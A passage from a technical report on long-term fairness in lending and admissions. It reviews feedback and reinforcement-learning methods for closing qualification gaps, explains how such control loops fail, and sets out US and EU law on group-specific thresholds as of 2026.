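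Both algorithms could also optimize directly for equal qualification rates. In the synthetic population, both brought the groups to equal, high rates, so equality did not require levelling down. R-TD3 had the lower loss, despite having no guarantee.

A stricter test used the loss from the eight-year example above, which also rewards correct rejections. Under the short-sighted policies, the synthetic population then moved to a line of equilibria short of full qualification, and R-TD3 generally brought it closer to full qualification. But on the Adult data, R-TD3 had no clear advantage over them. Yin and colleagues consider such failures a risk of using the method on real people. The result also weakens the case for learned policies, because the earlier comparison was with a lender that ignores defaults, which is easy to beat.

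### Raising an incentive until people respond

Zino, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control*, take a simpler approach that needs no training. A policymaker wants a population that follows the replicator equation to adopt some behaviour. The policymaker adds an incentive g to one of the payoffs and changes it according to

rate of change of g = p · (x − δ) · g

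where x is the share of people who have not yet adopted the behaviour, p sets the speed, and δ is a level below which the change would continue by itself. While x is above δ, the incentive grows faster and faster. Once x falls below δ, the incentive fades away.

In one simulation, people earn a payoff of 1 if they behave like the person they meet and 0 otherwise. At the start, 70% follow the old behaviour. Without an incentive, everyone would end up following it, because the tipping point is 50%. With δ set at 40%, everyone eventually switches to the new behaviour and the incentive falls back to zero. The incentive can reward people who adopt the new behaviour when others have not, or people who adopt it together. In the simulations, rewarding people who adopt it together worked faster, but the incentive peaked at a higher level.

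The policymaker doesn't have to know the payoffs. A cautious estimate of δ is enough for the first type of incentive, while the second also requires a rough upper limit on how far the old behaviour's payoff can exceed the new one's. But the policymaker does have to know which behaviour the incentive rewards. This is obvious for a direct payment, but a bank that moves a threshold may not know whether it is rewarding people for qualifying or for not qualifying. If it had the direction wrong, the method would strengthen the incentive for the wrong behaviour every year.

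The theory covers one population without groups or a classifier, but it suggests a remedy for the tipping-point example, in which B starts with 5% of its members qualified and its qualification rate collapses under separate thresholds. Suppose the bank gives every qualified member of B a bonus worth 0.05 on the payoff scale. It raises the bonus by 50% each year while B's rate is below 15%, and halves it each year after that. B's rate first falls to 3.4%, then recovers and reaches 22% after eight years, past the tipping point of 10.2%. The bonus disappears and B's rate settles at 86.8%.

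However, not knowing the payoffs is expensive, because the bonus peaks at 0.85 when anything above 0.12 in the first year would have started B's rate rising. The bonus would also have to reach qualified people whom the bank rejects, and the bank can't identify them from its own records.

Zino and colleagues prove that an incentive can fade to zero only if the population would stay at the target without it. Otherwise, the incentive has to remain. They also show that, for some games, a similar rule finds the necessary level automatically, because it keeps changing the incentive until the error is zero.

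A bank could copy this by widening the distance between two groups' thresholds a little every year that a gap remains. If the groups' transition probabilities differ, this could remove the gap that a purely proportional rule leaves. With imitation, however, the gap does not tend to close by itself. The accumulated correction would be largest just as the gap reached zero, and would open a new gap in the other direction.

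### Planning with a fitted model

Chen, Li and Zhang, in *Fairness In a Non-Stationary Environment From an Optimal Control Perspective* (2023), fit a response model first and then plan with it. Their state is the share of each group that still uses a service, such as a voice assistant, so their results bear on qualification gaps only by analogy. If the service works badly for a minority, its members leave, which reduces the data available for improving it. The fitted model is

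next share = joining rate · (1 − share) + staying rate · share

This has the same form as the transition model, with users in place of qualified people. Both rates rise as the service performs better for the group, and the researchers estimate the shape of that relationship from simulated users.

The planning method begins with a trial sequence of classifiers and simulates the population forward to the last round. It then works backwards, calculating how a small change in each round would affect the final shares, and adjusts the classifiers accordingly. It repeats both steps until the plan stops improving. The goal is for every group's share to approach 100%. If the goal were only a zero gap between groups, a plan could meet it by driving all groups away equally.

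In a synthetic test, 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority were active at the start. Minimising the average error led to final shares of 100% and 53%, and minimising the error of the worse-off group led to 90% and 76%. The full plan did better than both on the combined measure. On the Adult data, it raised the two groups' active shares from 70% and 50% to 93% and 78% when users reacted to the latest prediction, and to 100% and 81% when they left after three errors.

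On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, planning one round ahead worked as well as planning far ahead, which Chen and colleagues attribute to smoother population changes. Long-range planning had the clearest advantage when they scheduled an influx of minority users for round 50. It sacrificed less of the majority's accuracy in the earlier rounds because it took the influx into account, which a rule that reacts only to the current gap cannot do.

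The plan is a fixed sequence, so it runs in open loop and any error in the fitted model carries over into it. A bank could turn it into feedback by measuring the population and planning again every year. This approach should need far less data than L-UCBFair if the model has roughly the right form, but it may mislead the bank if people respond in a way the model cannot represent.

### Equal gains instead of equal rates

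*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) gives the learner a different fairness target, qualification gain parity, which requires the average total improvement in qualifications over time to be the same for both groups. If A's qualification rate rose from 55.8% to 65.8% and B's from 30% to 40%, the groups would have parity by a simple measure of gains, but the gap between their rates would still be 25.8 points.

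The result depends on how the designer measures a gain. Lear and Zhang use the difference between the cubes of a person's new and old credit levels, because they consider progress harder near the top. On a ten-point scale, a rise from 9 to 10 then counts as much as a rise from 1 to about 6.5. Equal gains on this measure can narrow the gap in ordinary points, since people who start lower have to rise by more points to make the same gain.

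To target the gap itself, Lear and Zhang add an imaginary round before the first, in which both groups have the same distribution of qualifications. One group's real head start then counts as a gain, and parity requires the other group to close that difference.

They also divide the difference in gains into three parts. The spurious effect is the difference that would arise if the bank rejected everyone. The direct effect comes from how each loan affects the person who gets it, compared with a rejection. The indirect effect arises because earlier loans change people's credit levels, and people at different levels would later rise or fall at different rates even without another loan. In training, the direct effect changed much more than the indirect one, so the algorithm reduced inequality mainly through the immediate benefits of loans.

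This led them to combine gain parity with benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The two goals are compatible if benefits are distributed similarly within both groups. Otherwise, giving people who would benefit equally the same chance of a loan can leave one group gaining more overall.

Lear and Zhang tested two versions of PPO, another standard reinforcement learning method, in three simulated loan markets. One version penalised unequal gains, and the other also penalised departures from benefit fairness. Two of the markets used repayment probabilities from real lending data. In the third, the groups started equal, but members of one were more likely to lose credit points for reasons unrelated to loans. Both versions reduced the difference in gains more than three comparison methods did.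 The first was fairly competitive on profit, while the second usually earned less. With the imaginary round included, both also brought the groups' qualifications closer together than the comparison methods did.

### Learning without seeing rejected applicants' outcomes

Yin and colleagues assume that the bank can observe the whole population's qualifications. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* drops this assumption. The bank trains a second model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and combines these predictions with real repayment records. The error in a group's measured qualification rate is the group's rejection rate multiplied by the second model's average error on rejected applicants.

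Suppose the bank rejects 64% of B, as in the main setting, and overestimates the share of qualified people among those rejected by 10 points. B's rate then appears to be 36.4% instead of 30%. If the predictions for A are correct, the gap seems to be 19.4 points when it is 25.8. A learning algorithm might learn to shrink the measured gap by rejecting more of the people whom the model overrates.

The paper's algorithm, SELLF, adds a penalty that grows when rejected applicants look very different from those the bank has ever accepted. This pushes it to accept some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, so that it has data to base its predictions on. The table compares SELLF with PPO, which maximises reward alone, and with a fairness algorithm that has access to everyone's true outcome. The lending test used equality of opportunity. The school test used the qualification gap, and the decision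 was whether to offer a place on a preparatory course. In both tests, the target was to keep the average disparity, measured here as a plain difference, below 0.05.

| Algorithm | Disparity in lending | Profit in lending | Qualification gap in school test | Reward in school test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 625 | 0.15 | 220 |
| Fairness algorithm with true outcomes | 0.05 | 157 | 0.12 | 69 |
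| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.12 | 132 |
| SELLF, rejecting the least promising outright | 0.05 | 326 | 0.14 | 158 |

In lending, SELLF almost eliminated the disparity but earned about 60% less than PPO. The last version automatically rejected anyone whose chance of acceptance was below 25%. It explored less, earned more and still roughly met the target.

The school test is closer to the aim of equal qualification rates, and every algorithm failed it. According to the paper, this was because students' starting points and how their results changed over time mattered more than the decisions. The disadvantaged group's results improved under all the algorithms, most under SELLF. But even perfect information about outcomes did not bring the gap below 0.12, so better learning may not help if the available decisions have too little influence.

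Some recent work avoids learning altogether. The investment policies in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* follow a simple rule, but the lender has to know in advance how a loan changes a borrower's score.

### Trying thresholds on real applicants

Exploration is easy in a simulator but may take a very long time in a real population. Yin and colleagues trained L-UCBFair for 2,000 steps and R-TD3 for 200,000, and in each step the whole population responded. If people take a year to respond, even the shorter training would last 2,000 years. The simulated episodes could also restart from a new state, whereas a bank has only one population and must continue with it after making mistakes. SELLF trained for 500,000 steps, but each was a single application, so a large lender might collect that many fairly quickly. It would still have to wait to see how its decisions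 changed people's later qualifications.

Applicants bear much of the harm from exploration. An exploration bonus favours the thresholds the bank knows least about, which may include extreme ones. Valdrighi and colleagues note that exploration raises ethical problems in some settings, and give the example of deciding bail by a coin flip. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* suggests learning from historical records when live experiments would be unacceptable. Such records contain little information about thresholds the bank has never used.

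Training in a simulator avoids these harms, but the policy then learns from whatever response to acceptance is built into the simulator. In Yin and colleagues' simulations, easier acceptance lowers qualification rates. In the lending simulations of Lear and Zhang and of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a repaid loan raises a borrower's score, and easier approval doesn't lead anyone to prepare less. A policy could learn from the first kind of simulator that strictness helps a group and from the second that loans do, but neither result would be evidence of how a real bank's applicants respond.

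If a bank relies on the imitation model, it has much less to learn. Raab and Liu's rule mainly requires κ, the effect of a slightly stricter threshold on the log-odds of being qualified. The bank can estimate κ each year by subtracting A's change in log-odds from B's and dividing by the distance between their thresholds. Anything that shifts both groups' log-odds equally cancels out. In the first round of the main example, this estimate is 1.25, close to the true value of 1.24. Testing the wrong direction for one year, with a gain of −0.1, would widen the gap from 25.8 points to about 29.

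This estimate gets worse as the policy succeeds. After 20 years of feedback, the thresholds are only 0.008 apart, a difference that changes the gap by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Random yearly shocks of 2.5 points would hide an effect that small. To notice if the response had changed direction, the bank would have to keep varying its thresholds on purpose, even after the groups were nearly equal.

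## Checking how the feedback loop can fail

A bank's feedback rule may fail even if the bank has measured the response direction correctly. The bank can check for some of the causes on paper before it changes any threshold, but others show up only once the rule is running.

### Targets that no threshold can reach

In the transition model, a group's qualification rate stops changing when as many people become qualified as cease to be. If g0 is the share of unqualified people who become qualified and g1 the share of qualified people who remain so, this means

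g0 · (1 − s) = (1 − g1) · s, and therefore s = g0 / (g0 + 1 − g1)

A threshold affects s only through g0 and g1. Each is an average of what happens after acceptance and after rejection, so g0 has to lie between T00 and T01, and g1 between T10 and T11. If acceptance helps everybody, s is lowest when the bank rejects the whole group and highest when it accepts the whole group:

lowest s = T00 / (T00 + 1 − T10)

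highest s = T01 / (T01 + 1 − T11)

If acceptance makes everybody complacent, the two limits swap places. Zhang and colleagues show that thresholds can equalise two groups only if the groups' ranges between these limits overlap.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays qualified after acceptance (T11) | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Stays qualified after rejection (T10) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Becomes qualified after acceptance (T01) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
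| Becomes qualified after rejection (T00) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lowest attainable rate | 33% | 14% |
| Highest attainable rate | 83% | 31% |

These two groups' qualification rates can't become equal. The bank could bring them no closer than 2.6 percentage points apart, by rejecting everyone in A and accepting everyone in B. If training for new borrowers raised B's T01 to 0.25, B could reach 36% and the groups' possible rates would overlap narrowly, but the bank would still have to reject almost everyone in A to equalise them.

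Once the programme is running, a sign of failure is that the gap stops shrinking however far the bank raises the gain, while the threshold for one group moves towards accepting everybody and the threshold for the other towards accepting nobody.

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, consider what to change when thresholds are not enough. In their model, a borrower's chance of repaying in future rises by k after paying on time and falls by c · k after paying late. Rejected applicants' chances do not change. A loan therefore helps, on average, anyone whose chance of paying on time is above c/(1 + c). When c is 2, this cutoff is two thirds, as in the earlier outcome curve.

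A threshold at this point gives both groups their best average result. If A's members have better repayment chances throughout the distribution, A gains at least as much as B, so the gap doesn't shrink. The lender can then narrow the gap only by moving A's threshold away from this point, which harms A without helping B. A lender that starts with a stricter threshold could help B by lending more, but only until it reaches this point.

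The alternative is to reduce c. If a late payment did only as much harm as an on-time payment does good, loans would help anyone with more than a 50% chance of paying on time. Zhang and Hosoi suggest softening the drop in credit score after a single late payment, offering mortgage forbearance on good terms in a crisis, and protecting tenants from the series of harms that follows an eviction. More affordable housing would help earlier by lowering everyone's risk.

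Their simulations compared changing thresholds alone, reducing c for everyone, and reducing c only for the disadvantaged group. A policymaker who cared mostly about equality often did best with thresholds alone, because making A worse off counted as progress. One who cared mostly about total improvement had more reason to reduce c only for the disadvantaged group. They also estimated repayment chances for Black and white mortgage applicants in Massachusetts. The white distribution was higher throughout, so the result about thresholds applied. The estimates used only four features of each loan. They also left out people who want a home but never apply, so the real gap is probably wider.

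### Errors in the measured gap

A feedback rule brings the measured gap to zero, so a biased measurement can leave a true gap. Suppose the bank always overestimates B's qualification rate by 5 points. In the main imitation setting, the qualification rates would settle at 42.9% for A and 37.9% for B, and the bank would report them as equal. A higher gain would bring the rates there sooner but would not shrink the gap.

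Such an error can come from biased records. If loan officers give borrowers from A an extra month before recording a default, A looks better than it is, and the rule would leave A less qualified than the other group. The error can also arise because the bank never sees the outcomes of rejected applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that exist only after acceptance, such as loan repayment. Demographic parity avoids this problem because a bank can check acceptance rates without knowing who would have repaid, so in this one respect the fixed constraint is more robust than a rule that needs qualification rates.

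Retraining doesn't necessarily remove the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from one trained on full data, even if people don't respond to its decisions. In the paper's counterexample, the model accepts only one kind of person, all of whom have good outcomes, so retraining never adds data about anybody else.

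The direct remedy is to lend to a few rejected applicants at random, whatever their score. If 10,000 people apply from B in the main setting, the bank rejects about 6,400. By lending to 128 of them (2%), the bank could estimate B's qualification rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points. About 118 of the 128 would default, so the estimate would be expensive.

The bank may also be accurately measuring the wrong thing. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) tested controllers that decide how much teaching simulated students get. One gave more teaching to the group that was behind on a chosen disparity measure and left the other group's teaching unchanged, which took 1.6 times the original amount of teaching. It narrowed the gap on that measure without lowering either group's average knowledge, but the gap in knowledge widened. Another narrowed the gap on the chosen measure further, but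 only by lowering one group's results. A bank can catch both problems by tracking the gap, each group's rate, and some outcome that the rule doesn't use.

Small samples add random error. If the bank learns the outcomes of 100 people from each community every year, the standard error is about 5 points for each rate and about 7 points for the gap between them. The rule responds to this noise as if it were a real gap. Even once the communities are equal, this would create true gaps of around 2 points with a gain of 0.1 and around 7 points with a gain of 0.8. Very low qualification rates cause a worse problem. If 5% of a community is qualified, a sample of 20 people contains no qualified person 36% of the time, and the feedback formula then divides by zero.

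Averaging several years of data reduces the noise, but it also means that the bank is reacting to old information.

### Delay and excessive gain

With the main setting's value of κ, the earlier formula for the gap near equilibrium is

next gap ≈ (1 − 1.245ε) · current gap

Above a gain of 0.80, the correction is larger than the gap, and the group that was behind ends up ahead. Above 1.61, the correction is more than twice the gap, so each new gap is larger than the last. In the full model, a gain of 1 would also overcorrect, turning the 25.8-point gap between A and B into a lead of about 8 points for B after one round.

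If the bank's measurements are one round old, it corrects a gap that has already changed:

next gap ≈ current gap − 1.245ε · previous gap

To see what this does, suppose the gap is multiplied by the same number z in every round. Then z² = z − 1.245ε, which gives

z = ½ ± √(¼ − 1.245ε)

When the gain exceeds 0.20, the number under the root is negative and the gap swings back and forth across zero. The swings die out only if the size of z, √(1.245ε), is below 1, which requires a gain below 0.80. Longer delays lower both limits.

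| Age of the measurements | Gap overshoots zero above a gain of | Swings never die out above a gain of |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| One round | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two rounds | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Three rounds | 0.08 | 0.36 |

With a gain of 0.5 and current data, the gap between A and B falls to about 1 point in three years. With data one year old, the gap falls to 9 points in the first year, but B then leads by 8 points in the second and 14 in the third. Old data can also make the group-blind rule overshoot. When the groups are equal, this rule corrects the overall qualification rate about as strongly as a gain of 0.5 corrects the gap, so with data two years old the overall rate would keep swinging above and below 42.9%.

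Lenders can't easily avoid such delays, because it can take them up to three years to find out whether a borrower repays a three-year loan. Missed payments in the first few months would be a quicker but less accurate signal.

Advertising systems that spread a budget over a campaign have the same problem. In tests in *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025), a controller that reacted too strongly made spending surge above its target and then collapse. Another averaged past spending before reacting, so it adjusted in late, coarse steps and performed worst of all the variants. A version limited to small adjustments kept spending smooth but underspent while it slowly caught up.

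The figure of 1.245 holds only for one set of payoffs and scores, and the limits shrink if people respond more strongly than the bank expects. *FairSense* (2025), which analyses fairness over time in machine-learning systems, makes a similar point about lending: the strength of the loop depends on factors such as the approval threshold and how far a default lowers a credit score, and a developer may find their combined effect hard to foresee. A bank unsure of its estimate should therefore stay well below the limits in the table.

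A decision system can also oscillate when nobody has tried to control a gap between groups. Zhang and colleagues found this in simulations based on 5,278 COMPAS records of defendants in the United States, in which a classifier with no fairness constraint determined who was incarcerated. They tracked the share of people who reoffend, which began at 52.3% among African Americans and 39.1% among Caucasians.

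When incarceration made everyone less likely to reoffend later, reoffending rates oscillated in 29% of the simulated cases. As an extreme example, suppose 90% of people reoffend if released and 9% if incarcerated, whatever they did before. A classifier that predicts a rate of 90% incarcerates nearly everybody, so the next rate is about 9%. It then releases nearly everybody, and the rate goes back to about 90%. When incarceration cut the chance of reoffending by no more than half, the rates settled in most of the simulated cases.

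Incarcerating only people with a predicted risk above 80%, instead of 50%, reduced the share of cases that oscillated from 29% to 12%. Lowering the cut-off to 20% raised the share to 36%. When incarceration made everyone more likely to reoffend, no case oscillated, because a high reoffending rate led to decisions that kept it high. The main imitation setting resembles the earlier cases, some of which oscillated, because the bank's response also pushes the rate back.

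An operator can tell oscillation from noise by its regularity. With measurements one round old and a gain near the upper limit, a full cycle takes about six rounds. Halving the gain should make the oscillation die down but would do little about random shocks to the groups themselves. *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* attributes many oscillations to enforcing constraints indirectly, and its method instead searches for thresholds that appear to meet the constraint.

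### Gaps that return after parity

Switching the rule off once the gap has closed is safe only if chance events don't reopen the gap. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* examines this risk in a model of college admissions where two groups start out identical and admission is fair in every round. Graduates are likely to succeed, and rejected applicants are much less likely to.

Luck matters most when groups are small and places are scarce. With ten people in each group and places for 10% of the population, chance alone could at some point put nearly all the successful people in one group. With 100 people in each group, the largest gap was typically about half as large.

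These gaps fade, but not always quickly. If the college has places for 30% of people and 90% of graduates succeed, the model's equations imply that a small gap halves in about five generations. If 99% succeed, it takes about 48, because almost all of a group's lead then carries over to the next generation.

An affinity advantage, which gives rejected members of the leading group a slightly better chance, makes the gap permanent. With the same 30% of places and a 90% success rate, an advantage of 3 percentage points leaves about 35% of the leading group and 20% of the trailing group successful. At 15 points, the trailing group eventually has no successful members. The paper predicts a similar effect if many institutions use similar algorithms that happen to favour the same group.

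A bank whose applicants all have the same transition probabilities could switch its rule off, since any new gap would shrink by itself. If applicants instead imitate others, nothing would close the gap once the rule was off, and under the random shocks assumed earlier (about 2.5 points a year in each community) it would typically reach 5 points within two years. The bank could return to a single threshold and restart the rule whenever the gap grew too large, but it would have to keep measuring the gap. With outcomes for only 100 people per community, the bank could not be confident that a gap was real unless it was at least about 14 points wide.

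### Groups and lenders outside the model

Raab and Liu's rule assumes that the bank's categories match the communities in which people copy one another. Suppose instead that 70% of the people in one category belong to community A and 30% to B, with the reverse in the other category. The recorded gap is then 40% of the true one, which weakens the correction by the same factor. The correction also reaches the wrong people 30% of the time, which again reduces its effect to 40%. With a gain of 0.1, the gap would halve in about 35 years instead of a little over five.

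A category may also contain communities that have no contact with each other. If B consists of two equally large villages with qualification rates of 10% and 50%, its average is 30%, as before. The bank applies one threshold to both, so the ratio of their odds of being qualified never changes. When B's average reaches 42.9% and the recorded gap is zero, one village is at about 19% and the other at 67%. The gap between the villages has grown from 40 points to 49, but the bank's figures don't show this. Comparing rates by district would reveal it.

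The loop can also fail when several lenders apply corrections at once. If five banks each make a fifth of the loans in a region, each bank's thresholds have about a fifth of the effect, and each bank might raise its gain fivefold to compensate. If all five did so, corrections that were each meant to act like a gain of 0.4 would together act like a gain of 2, which is above the limit of 1.61 even with current data.

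Lenders with different policies can also work against each other. Suppose one bank uses feedback with a gain of 0.1, another enforces demographic parity, and each makes half the loans. In the main setting, the gap would widen from 25.8 points to about 34 in one year, even though the feedback bank had applied its policy correctly. That bank would see a much weaker response than it would expect from its own thresholds, or a response in the wrong direction. Raab and Liu leave the case of several classifiers to future work but expect it to readily create unequal conditions between groups.

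The rule can also fail if applicants learn to raise their scores without becoming qualified. At the main setting's threshold, 15% of unqualified applicants get a loan. If each of them added half a point to their score, 30% would get one. Being unqualified would then be much more rewarding, and unless the bank reacted, the overall qualification rate would fall from 42.9% to about 29% in one round. The bank can detect this by checking whether people with a given score still repay as often as they used to.

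People may also stop applying, and the effect depends on who leaves. If unqualified members of B stay away, as in the example at the start of the report, B's measured rate rises and the bank relaxes its correction although nothing has improved. If a fifth of B's qualified members stayed away instead, the measured rate would fall from 30% to about 26%. The bank would respond with a stricter threshold for B, which could drive away more qualified members. The bank can't distinguish either change from a real one using repayment records, so it should compare the number of applicants with the size of each community and occasionally survey people who did not apply.

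## Judging whether group-specific thresholds are lawful and justified

A bank that uses the feedback rule could break the law even if the rule has no technical failures, because the bank's decisions would depend partly on group membership. The table shows the law on group-specific thresholds as of December 2026.

| Decision-maker and characteristic | Stricter for the disadvantaged group | Looser for the disadvantaged group |
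|---|---|---|
| US bank, race or sex | Unlawful | Unlawful (until July 2026, possible within a special programme) |
| US bank, old age | Unlawful in a credit score | Lawful |
| US employer's test, race or sex | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| US university, race | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| EU lender or employer, ethnic origin or sex | Unlawful | Possible only as positive action, within narrow limits |

The general bans cover both looser and stricter thresholds for a group. The exceptions have only covered looser ones, so they never helped a bank in the main imitation setting, where closing the gap means setting a stricter threshold for the less qualified group.

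### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars creditors from considering these characteristics in "any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants", in the words of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A lender may, however, use age to favour an elderly applicant. If a bank's groups are races, an applicant from B who is refused a loan with a score of 0.05 has a claim, because an applicant from A with the same score would get the loan. If the response direction were reversed, applicants from A would have the same claim.

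The main exception was the special purpose credit programme, which offers loans to a class of people who would not meet the lender's usual standards. Until 2026, a bank could define that class by race or sex if its members probably would not get the credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms. A looser threshold for group B might have qualified as such a programme.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, bars profit-making lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programmes. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but must show for each participant that they would otherwise have refused the loan because of that characteristic. Consumer advocates objected that no lender would supply such evidence, because doing so would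 amount to admitting discrimination. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

The CFPB reasons that the Act already forbids refusing credit because of race or sex, so no programme is needed to overcome such refusals. Opponents reply that Congress created the exception because a ban on discrimination was not enough. Raab and Liu's model illustrates the opponents' point, since a gap between groups can last indefinitely when everybody faces the same threshold. But the model does not show whether Congress meant lenders to correct such a gap by race.

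The new prohibition does not cover programmes that nonprofits run without a for-profit partner, or those that a statute expressly authorises for economically disadvantaged people, though other laws still apply to both. In August, seven agencies withdrew their 2022 statement encouraging special purpose credit programmes. The Federal Register notice, *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026), states that federal law does not authorise general "equity" remedies without specific cases of unlawful discrimination.

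The April rule also made a single threshold safer for lenders. Regulation B had long allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group more than another without a good business reason. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not support such claims. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing them too. Mortgage lenders still face some risk, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general also said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending.

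The courts may overturn the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed on 29 October. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If the plaintiffs win, banks might again be able to offer looser standards to a disadvantaged racial group, though a stricter threshold for that group would remain unlawful.

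### Hiring and university admission in the United States

Employers have even less freedom to use group-specific thresholds. In the 1980s, some employment tests ranked applicants only against others of their own race, a practice called within-group norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice and the use of different cut-off scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

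Portland State University's course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* gives a more permissive reading, under which an employer may consider group membership if this makes the test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. Even that reading would not justify group-specific thresholds here, because in the main setting the rules that reduce the loss from errors accept fewer people from B, and demographic parity, which equalizes acceptance rates, increases that loss.

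For universities, the leading case is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court objected that the universities' aims were too vague to measure, their racial categories were crude, race counted against some applicants, and the programmes had no logical end point. A feedback rule has a measurable target, and its thresholds converge as the gap closes. But it still counts group membership against individuals, and random shocks may prevent the bank or university from ever switching it off.

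Lawyers disagree about how far the decision applies beyond admissions. Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal argued that the decision concerned only colleges, and that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee does not restrict private lenders. The CFPB cited the decision in support of its rule but declined to decide whether the Act's exception for special programmes is unconstitutional.

### The European Union

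EU directives ban discrimination based on ethnic origin or sex in employment and in services such as lending. Member states may allow positive action, which means measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to these characteristics. A stricter threshold for the disadvantaged group would be hard to present as compensation, because it denies loans to the people it affects and any benefit goes to others later.

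The Court of Justice has also limited the use of looser standards, mostly in cases about women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it ruled against a German scheme that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. A threshold set by formula is automatic, like the scheme in *Kalanke*, so a lender would at least have to add a genuine individual review. How a court would apply these rulings to credit is uncertain.

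Statistical accuracy is not a reliable defence either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an open-ended exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. A lender that used the group-specific optimum for men and women would rely on the same kind of argument.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most credit scoring, recruitment and university admission systems as high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement addresses the feedback loop in which a bank learns only from the applicants it accepted. Article 15 does not require equal qualification rates across groups or authorise separate thresholds for them.

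Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. This permission does not extend to setting different thresholds for different groups. Providers must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which makes it difficult to use a feedback rule that has to keep measuring each group's qualification rate.

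The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender can check the current consolidated text for the applicable date.

### Alternatives to group thresholds

A bank could define its groups by locality. The CFPB confirms that lenders may target areas or income levels if the programme is open to everyone there and the criteria are not proxies for a prohibited characteristic. A bank that chose districts because of their racial make-up would struggle to meet the second condition. A bank would have a better case with evidence that people mainly copy their neighbours, since Raab and Liu define groups by who copies whom.

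A correction based on locality loses most of its effect if the real communities are racial groups spread across districts, as in the earlier example of mismatched categories. ICBA, an association of community banks, similarly argues in *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026) that excluding race and sex makes special programmes less effective in underserved areas.

The direction of the correction also matters. If a bank had to be stricter in less qualified districts, and these were mostly Black, the policy would look like redlining, the practice of denying credit to minority neighbourhoods. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that a company's practice of putting electricity meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district could be ethnic discrimination, and that a resident who was not Roma could complain about it.

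Support for applicants avoids most of these problems, and it can narrow a gap even when it is open to everybody. Suppose a training course helps one in ten unqualified people in each community become qualified. B has more unqualified people, so its qualification rate rises from 30% to 37%, while A's rises from 55.8% to 60.2%. In the main imitation setting, the average then drifts back to 42.9%, but the ratio of the communities' odds stays at its new, lower level. The gap settles at 22.8 points instead of 25.8. One round of feedback with a gain of 0.1 achieves about the same reduction, but the course does it without setting different thresholds for different groups. The bank or a public body would have to pay for the course, and A would end 1.5 points below its original rate.

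The same distinction applies to the structural changes that Zhang and Hosoi studied. A lender could soften the penalty for a late payment for all customers, but softening it for only one racial group would raise the same legal question as separate thresholds. The lender has more freedom in advertising because the CFPB's rule expressly allows it to encourage one group to apply.

Uniform threshold changes are the easiest to defend in court, but in the imitation model they do little for equality.

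### Equal futures and equal treatment

The best argument for the feedback rule is that a single threshold also harms people. In the main setting, it leaves B almost 26 points behind indefinitely, so people born into B grow up with fewer qualified neighbours to copy. Suppose 1,000 people from B apply every year. Over 20 years, feedback with a gain of 0.1 would refuse about 38 qualified applicants whom the original threshold would have accepted. But by the second year, more of B's qualified people would have loans than before. By the end, about 120 more of each year's 1,000 applicants would be qualified, and about 80 more would get loans.

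Group A loses about as much as B gains, with about 120 fewer people per 1,000 qualified and about 80 fewer getting loans. If the groups are the same size, the totals barely change, so a defender of the rule has to argue that equality matters in itself or that gains to the worse-off group count for more.

The best argument against the rule is that it harms some individuals to benefit others. The 38 applicants would have repaid, and the bank refused them because of their group. A defender can answer that any threshold refuses some people who would repay, and that the common threshold already refuses about 50 qualified applicants from B every year. But the bank refuses those 50 because of their scores, a reason it could also give to someone from A.

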